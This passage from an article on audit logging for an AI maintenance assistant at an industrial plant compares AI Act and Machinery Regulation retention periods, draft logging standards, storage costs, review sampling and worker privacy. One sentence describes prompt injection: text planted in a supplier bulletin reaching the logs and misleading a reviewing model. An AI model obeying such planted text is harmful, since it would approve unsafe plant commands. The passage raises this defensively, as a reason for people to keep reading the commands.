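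| Requirement | Who or what it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | Ability to record throughout the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Six months |
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Interventions and safety software versions | Five years after the upload |
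| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Self-evolving safety systems | One year after collection |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Security events in control systems | No fixed number of months |

Many maintenance assistants won't be high-risk under the Act, but their owners need logs for the same practical reasons. The Act's six-month minimum is too short for some faults. If the assistant raises P-101's alarm limit in January and the bearing fails in September, a log kept for only six months would no longer contain the change. Records of commands should last at least until the affected equipment's next overhaul.

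The AI-specific standards are still unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a European draft meant to support the AI Act, went out for comment on 28 May. According to VDE, the German electrotechnical association, the European draft's topics include how to choose events to log according to risk and what to log for deployers' monitoring.

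The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has useful advice for a plant that can't wait for the final standard. It makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log and calls for a documented plan for failures such as a full log memory. It also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what they need to log until the system is running, so P-101's engineers should expect to add fields after the first incident they can't explain.

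### The costs of logging

Text logs need little storage. If each call takes 200 kilobytes, including everything the model received, 200 calls a day take up about 15 gigabytes a year. Photographs and raw vibration recordings take much more, so it may be worth keeping those only for calls that led to a command or a safety-related answer. CEN-CENELEC also warns in its draft that logging can slow an AI system down.

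Reviewers don't have time to read 200 records a day with care, and a small random sample misses rare errors. If 1% of records contain errors, someone who reads 20 has an 18% chance of finding at least one, and would have to read about 300 for a 95% chance. A better routine is for someone to read every command and every answer about isolation, and to sample the rest.

A language model could help by reading all the records, but text planted in a supplier bulletin may also appear in the log and mislead the model. A person should therefore still read the commands, even when the model approves.

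Detailed logging conflicts with worker privacy. A manager can see from the log that operator 27 asked the same basic question four times, or stopped typing for 40 minutes on a night shift. If the manager uses this in a performance review, technicians will stop asking questions they're embarrassed about, including some about safety. Article 19 makes its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to other law, in particular data protection law. The draft standard mentions limiting collection and removing identifying details.

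P-101's log identifies the operator by number, and a separate office can keep the list that matches numbers to names. The plant can delete ordinary questions much sooner than commands and approvals, and it can forbid the use of any of these records in staff appraisals. It can't make approvals fully anonymous, because an investigator has to be able to find out who approved a command and ask what that person knew.

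Logs can help prevent a second accident, but they do little to prevent the first when the action is fast. The record of a bad `start_pump` call might show to the second when the motor caught a technician's hand, but only after the injury. A plant that can't yet afford both the gateway and more detailed logs should install the gateway first.
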